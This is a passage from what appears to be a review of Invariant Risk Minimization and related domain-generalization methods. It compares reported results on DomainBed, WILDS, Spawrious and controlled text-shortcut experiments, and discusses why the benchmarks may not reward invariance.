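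DomainBed offers two other ways to choose hyperparameters. One is cross-validation across environments, which trains on all but one of the training environments, measures accuracy on the one left out, and repeats this for each. Colored MNIST has only two training environments at a time, so this leaves one to train on, with no differences between environments to penalise. Accuracy fell to between 29% and 43%, depending on the method.

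The other way uses validation images from the test environment. A real user would not have these, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They evaluated each method on the test environment only 20 times, once per setting, with no early stopping. IRM then reached 70.2% on Colored MNIST and ERM 58.5%. If both methods get about 73% on the two easier tests, as a network trained on greyscale images does, these averages imply about 65% for IRM and 30% for ERM on the reversed colours. So the search produced IRM networks that mostly ignored colour, but the training environments gave no way to recognise them. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7% with the same selection method.

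Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Many later papers nevertheless report results that depend on the test environment. Chen and colleagues chose the models for their main comparison this way, following Ramé and colleagues:

| Method | Colored MNIST (%) | Rotated MNIST (%) | VLCS (%) | PACS (%) | TerraIncognita (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
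| ERM | 54.5 | 97.8 | 76.9 | 80.2 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 55.7 | 98.0 | 75.9 | 80.2 | 33.6 | 68.7 |
| Fishr | 62.0 | 97.9 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 37.3 | 71.2 |
| Closed-form alignment | 62.5 | 97.9 | 77.4 | 81.6 | 38.4 | 71.5 |

Closed-form alignment, which matches the gradients and Hessians of the classifier head, is on average 2.3 points more accurate than ERM across five datasets. Most of this gain comes from Colored MNIST, where the choice of model matters most. On the other four datasets, the gain averages one point. Chen and colleagues claim only to have matched existing methods.

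They also tested linear heads on features they had processed so that an invariant predictor should exist. Closed-form alignment raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 84.6% to 86.2% on Waterbirds, from 72.2% to 74.2% on celebrity photographs and from 68.8% to 69.7% on a task about pairs of sentences. Fishr did better on the sentence pairs, at 71.6%, but worse than ERM on the celebrity photographs. These gains are small, possibly because the processing had already removed much of the spurious information.

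### WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with real-world shifts, such as a new hospital, a new camera or a later year. It includes only datasets where the shift clearly lowers accuracy. For instance, a tumour detector trained with ERM was 93.2% accurate on new slides from its training hospitals but 70.3% accurate at a different hospital. WILDS also provides validation data from environments in neither the training set nor the test set, which gives users a realistic way to choose a penalty weight. Koh and colleagues found that validating on this data generally worked at least as well as validating on the training environments.

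IRM ran on nine of the ten datasets. Higher is better for every measure in this table:

| Data and environments | Measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal photographs, 323 cameras | F1 score averaged over species | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumour slides, 5 hospitals | accuracy (%) | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Cell images, 51 laboratory batches | accuracy (%) | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
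| Molecules, 120,084 structural types | average precision (%) | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Land use from satellites, years and regions | worst-region accuracy (%) | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Wealth from satellites, 23 countries | worst-case correlation | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Product reviews, 2,586 users | accuracy at 10th percentile of users (%) | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Program code, 8,421 repositories | accuracy (%) | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
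| Online comments, 16 demographic groups | worst-group accuracy (%) | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

IRM scored lower than ERM on eight datasets, though on the tumour slides and the wealth data the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. The exception was toxic comment detection, where the penalty probably didn't cause the improvement. Koh and colleagues explain that their versions of IRM and CORAL drew examples from the minority group more often. Shi and colleagues list 66.2% for reweighting the examples without any penalty, almost the same as IRM's 66.3%.

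Fish had mixed results on the six WILDS datasets that Shi and colleagues tried. It beat every other method they list on the comments (72.8%), the tumour slides (74.7%) and land use (34.6%), and led slightly on the wealth data. On product reviews it was half a point below ERM. Shi and colleagues describe its result on the animal photographs as similar to the best method's, but it scored 22.0, against 31.0 for ERM and 32.8 for CORAL. They attribute its weaker results on the reviews and photographs to the large number of environments in those datasets.

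The lead on the tumour slides is also uncertain, because accuracy across the paper's own ERM runs had a standard deviation of 12 points. In a separate comparison on land use, Fish scored 34.3%, Fish with randomly filled minibatches scored 33.4%, and ERM scored 31.7%. About two thirds of Fish's gain over ERM remained when training didn't use information about which environment each image came from.

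### A shortcut that IRM removes and one that it doesn't

Results from 2026 vary just as much. In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) compared IRM with a method that penalises an image classifier for relying on the same regions as a second network trained to recognise the background. They used Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog pictures in which each breed has its usual backgrounds during training and different ones in the test.

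| Task | ERM, worst group (%) | IRM, worst group (%) | CORAL, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 25.1 | 64.6 | 59.2 |
| Waterbirds | 23.7 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| Spawrious, easy version | 84.1 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| Spawrious, hard version | 54.9 | 35.2 | 53.7 |

The first two rows probably exaggerate the effect of the penalties, because ERM drew its training examples at random, while IRM and CORAL drew equally from each environment. On Waterbirds, all five methods that sampled equally scored between 84% and 86%, although their penalties differ widely, which suggests that balanced sampling produced much of the improvement. Sampling can't explain the last row, where CORAL stayed close to ERM while IRM lost almost 20 points.

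### Reversed shortcuts in text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, by Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, is the most systematic test of IRM on text among the works discussed here. The researchers built environments in which they knew the shortcut and controlled its strength. They used DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million parameters, to turn each text into 768 features. They kept DistilBERT frozen and trained only a linear classifier on those features, so ERM and IRMv1 adjusted the same weights and differed only in their objective.

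The three tasks were to tell helpful from unhelpful book reviews on Amazon, to sort news articles into four topics, and to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. Each task came with three kinds of shortcut:

- **Label-generated:** the label determines a code word, such as "sun" or "moon", which the researchers inserted before common words like "the" and "of". The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They also made 20% of the training labels wrong, so that the code word could compete with the text.
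- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influences both the label and the code word. The word misreported that variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection bias:** the texts stay as they are, but the researchers kept more of the examples in which some existing property agrees with the label. The property was the star rating for reviews and the length for news and plots. It agreed in 70% and 90% of the examples.

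In the test data, all the shortcuts pointed the wrong way:

| Shortcut | Task | ERM, reversed (%) | IRM, reversed (%) | Gain from IRM (points) | Loss in distribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Reviews | 11.7 | 67.2 | 55.5 | 5.6 |
| Label-generated | News | 41.7 | 79.8 | 38.1 | 4.1 |
| Label-generated | Plots | 14.7 | 72.8 | 58.1 | 2.2 |
| Confounding | Reviews | 50.1 | 63.8 | 13.7 | 3.6 |
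| Confounding | News | 24.4 | 69.9 | 45.5 | 11.7 |
| Confounding | Plots | 62.2 | 69.1 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Selection bias | Reviews | 54.4 | 72.1 | 17.7 | 5.5 |
| Selection bias | News | 75.6 | 83.6 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Selection bias | Plots | 20.9 | 70.1 | 49.2 | 7.8 |

IRM was more accurate than ERM in all nine settings when the shortcut was reversed, and less accurate in all nine when the test data resembled the training data. IRM has the higher expected accuracy if the chance of a reversal is above 4% for plots with a label-generated code word, or above 36% for news with selection bias. Someone who had validation data only from the training environments would have picked ERM every time.

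Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight by accuracy on the reversed data, as DomainBed's third selection method does. That probably inflates the results only a little, because with the label-generated code words and at least 10% label noise, all four weights they tried, from 50 to 125, beat ERM by 11 points or more.

The confounding results are less reliable. According to the text accompanying the search over penalty weights, every version of IRM consistently outperformed ERM, but the accuracies listed for confounding show ERM ahead at every weight and noise level. In that search, ERM gets between 78% and 88% on the news task, compared with 24.4% in the main results, so the two sets of runs almost certainly used different test conditions.

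### Smaller differences and noisier labels

The training environments above differ by 20 percentage points in the strength of most shortcuts. Grunenwald and colleagues tested how large this difference must be for IRM to help by moving the two strengths closer together while keeping their average the same. With no difference, IRM did no better than ERM, as the theory predicts. Even a small difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and its accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

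They also varied the share of wrong training labels from zero to 25%. As that share rose, ERM's accuracy on reversed data fell from 41% to 6% for reviews with a code word generated from the label, while IRM's stayed between 67% and 68%. IRM's advantage is therefore largest where the text itself predicts the training label poorly. For news without label noise, ERM reached 81% accuracy and IRM, at the standard penalty weight, only 73%.

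The noise rate was the same in both environments. With a yes-or-no label, different rates would change the share of positive labels given any feature, so even the relationship between the text's meaning and the label would no longer be invariant. A similar problem arises if a class is more common in one environment than in another. Suppose that a phrase appears in 60% of romances and 20% of thrillers. If the two genres are equally common, 75% of the plots with the phrase are romances. If only a fifth of all plots are romances, the share drops to 43%, even though the phrase is just as common within each genre. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the classes balanced in every environment and warn that their results for plots depend on this balance.

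### Gender and actors' names

Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies, contains a real shortcut, unlike the artificial code words before every "the". Many professions have more men or more women, and names and pronouns reveal the person's gender. Grunenwald and colleagues paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and never in the test. They again added label noise, at a rate of 25%.

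Across ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM, and it rose for every pair. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), because ERM relies more on gender when the rest of the text helps less. But for attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM reached only 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing. The link between gender and profession is real, but the researchers created the difference between the environments.

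The last task, ActorCorr, used film reviews, 5% of which had an actor's name inserted. Morgan Freeman's name was added to positive reviews and Adam Sandler's to negative ones, always in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. DistilBERT may already associate these names with certain kinds of film, so the names are harder to treat as noise.

| Test reviews | ERM (%) | IRM, penalty weight 100 (%) |
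|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| All three together | 73.9 | 70.4 |

IRM was far less sensitive to the names than ERM, although it did not improve overall accuracy (last row). The overall figure doesn't reflect this lower sensitivity because ERM's gains from helpful names offset its losses from misleading ones. A penalty weight of 10 gave an overall accuracy of 74.5%, slightly better than ERM's, but reduced the average harm from misleading names only from 18.6 points to 14.6.

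At a weight of 100 the average harm was 4.9 points, but this average also masks opposite effects. Inserting Morgan Freeman into negative reviews still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while inserting Adam Sandler into positive reviews raised it by 5.1, because the model had begun to treat Sandler as a sign of a good film. A single penalty weight apparently suppresses the influence of the two names at different rates, so the average can make the model look invariant when it is not invariant for either class.

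### Language models

The first attempts to train language models this way used the game version of IRM, in which each environment has its own classifier head. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021), by Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, uses this version because it requires few changes to the model. The heads are separate copies of the last layer, which turns features into scores for every word in the vocabulary, and the environments share the rest of the network.

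With 768 features and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, each extra head adds 23 million weights. According to *Domain Generalization* (2022), a survey of causal methods, the approach is appealing because nobody knows the causal structure behind ordinary text, so differences between sources have to take its place. Grunenwald and colleagues report that the benefits were clearer when Peyrard and colleagues removed a known bias under controlled conditions than when they trained on broad, varied collections of text. They describe a similar pattern in 2023 work by Zhou, Mao and colleagues, who altered demographic terms in the training text and applied an invariance loss during fine-tuning. This reduced stereotyped associations without lowering accuracy on the task.

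There is little evidence on larger models. DistilBERT is small by current standards, and Grunenwald and colleagues trained at most a few thousand weights on top of it. A network that can adjust all its weights could memorise the exceptions to a shortcut, which would make the IRMv1 penalty vanish, so these results may not carry over to full fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues reported that nobody had yet tried such methods on text generation with LoRA.

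Lopez-Paz proposes a different use of the idea for large language models, without a penalty. The environments are the contexts in which someone asks a question: a persona, an academic discipline, a way of framing it or a language. The model answers the same question in several contexts and is then asked what is invariant across the answers. Fine-tuning on the result is optional. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that the contexts of one model are not independent sources. Comparing them can reveal that an answer depends on the framing, but not that the whole training corpus contains the same mistake. Finding such mistakes would require other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

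### Poor methods or unsuitable benchmarks

One explanation for IRM's poor record is that most benchmarks do not contain the problem it was designed to solve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, outside Colored MNIST, the DomainBed environments change what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. For example, a sketch of a dog and a photograph of one are both labelled "dog". Under such a covariate shift, IRM has no advantage over ERM even in theory. Ramé and colleagues draw the same distinction between shifts in diversity, such as from photographs to drawings, and shifts in correlation.

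Research on language supports this explanation. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, but the same method did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

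Unsuitable environments can explain why IRM does no better than ERM, but not why it does much worse. With a penalty weight of zero, IRM is ERM, so a search that includes very small weights should do about as well as ERM. On WILDS, IRM scored 16 points below ERM on the animal photographs and 22 points below on the cell images, even though Koh and colleagues tuned the weight on separate validation environments. Either the smallest weight they tried was still harmful, or some other part of the training, such as how it draws minibatches, caused the gap.

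Poor results on the hard version of Spawrious are also hard to attribute to the benchmark, since it does contain a shortcut. Colored MNIST contains one too, and Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained on it from a correct starting point drifted back to using colour under every penalty they tried. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Environments that expose the shortcut are necessary. They were usually enough in Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments, which used a linear head on fixed features, but often not in experiments that trained whole networks.

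In most of the successful tests, the researchers knew the shortcut and built the environments around it. Someone who can label the shortcut can use a simpler method such as group DRO, which beat IRM by 3.7 points on the WILDS comments and by 1.5 on Medina and colleagues' version of Waterbirds. IRM would be most useful where nobody has identified the shortcut but the available data sources differ in how strongly it predicts the label.

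Oil and gas drilling may be such a case. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) used one minute of surface measurements to predict how violently a drill bit far below was sticking and slipping. They treated each well, with its own rock, length and equipment, as an environment, and tested on wells that were not in the training data. IRM improved on ordinary training by 8%, and an adversarial method, which looks for features that do not reveal which well the data came from, improved on ordinary training by 10%.
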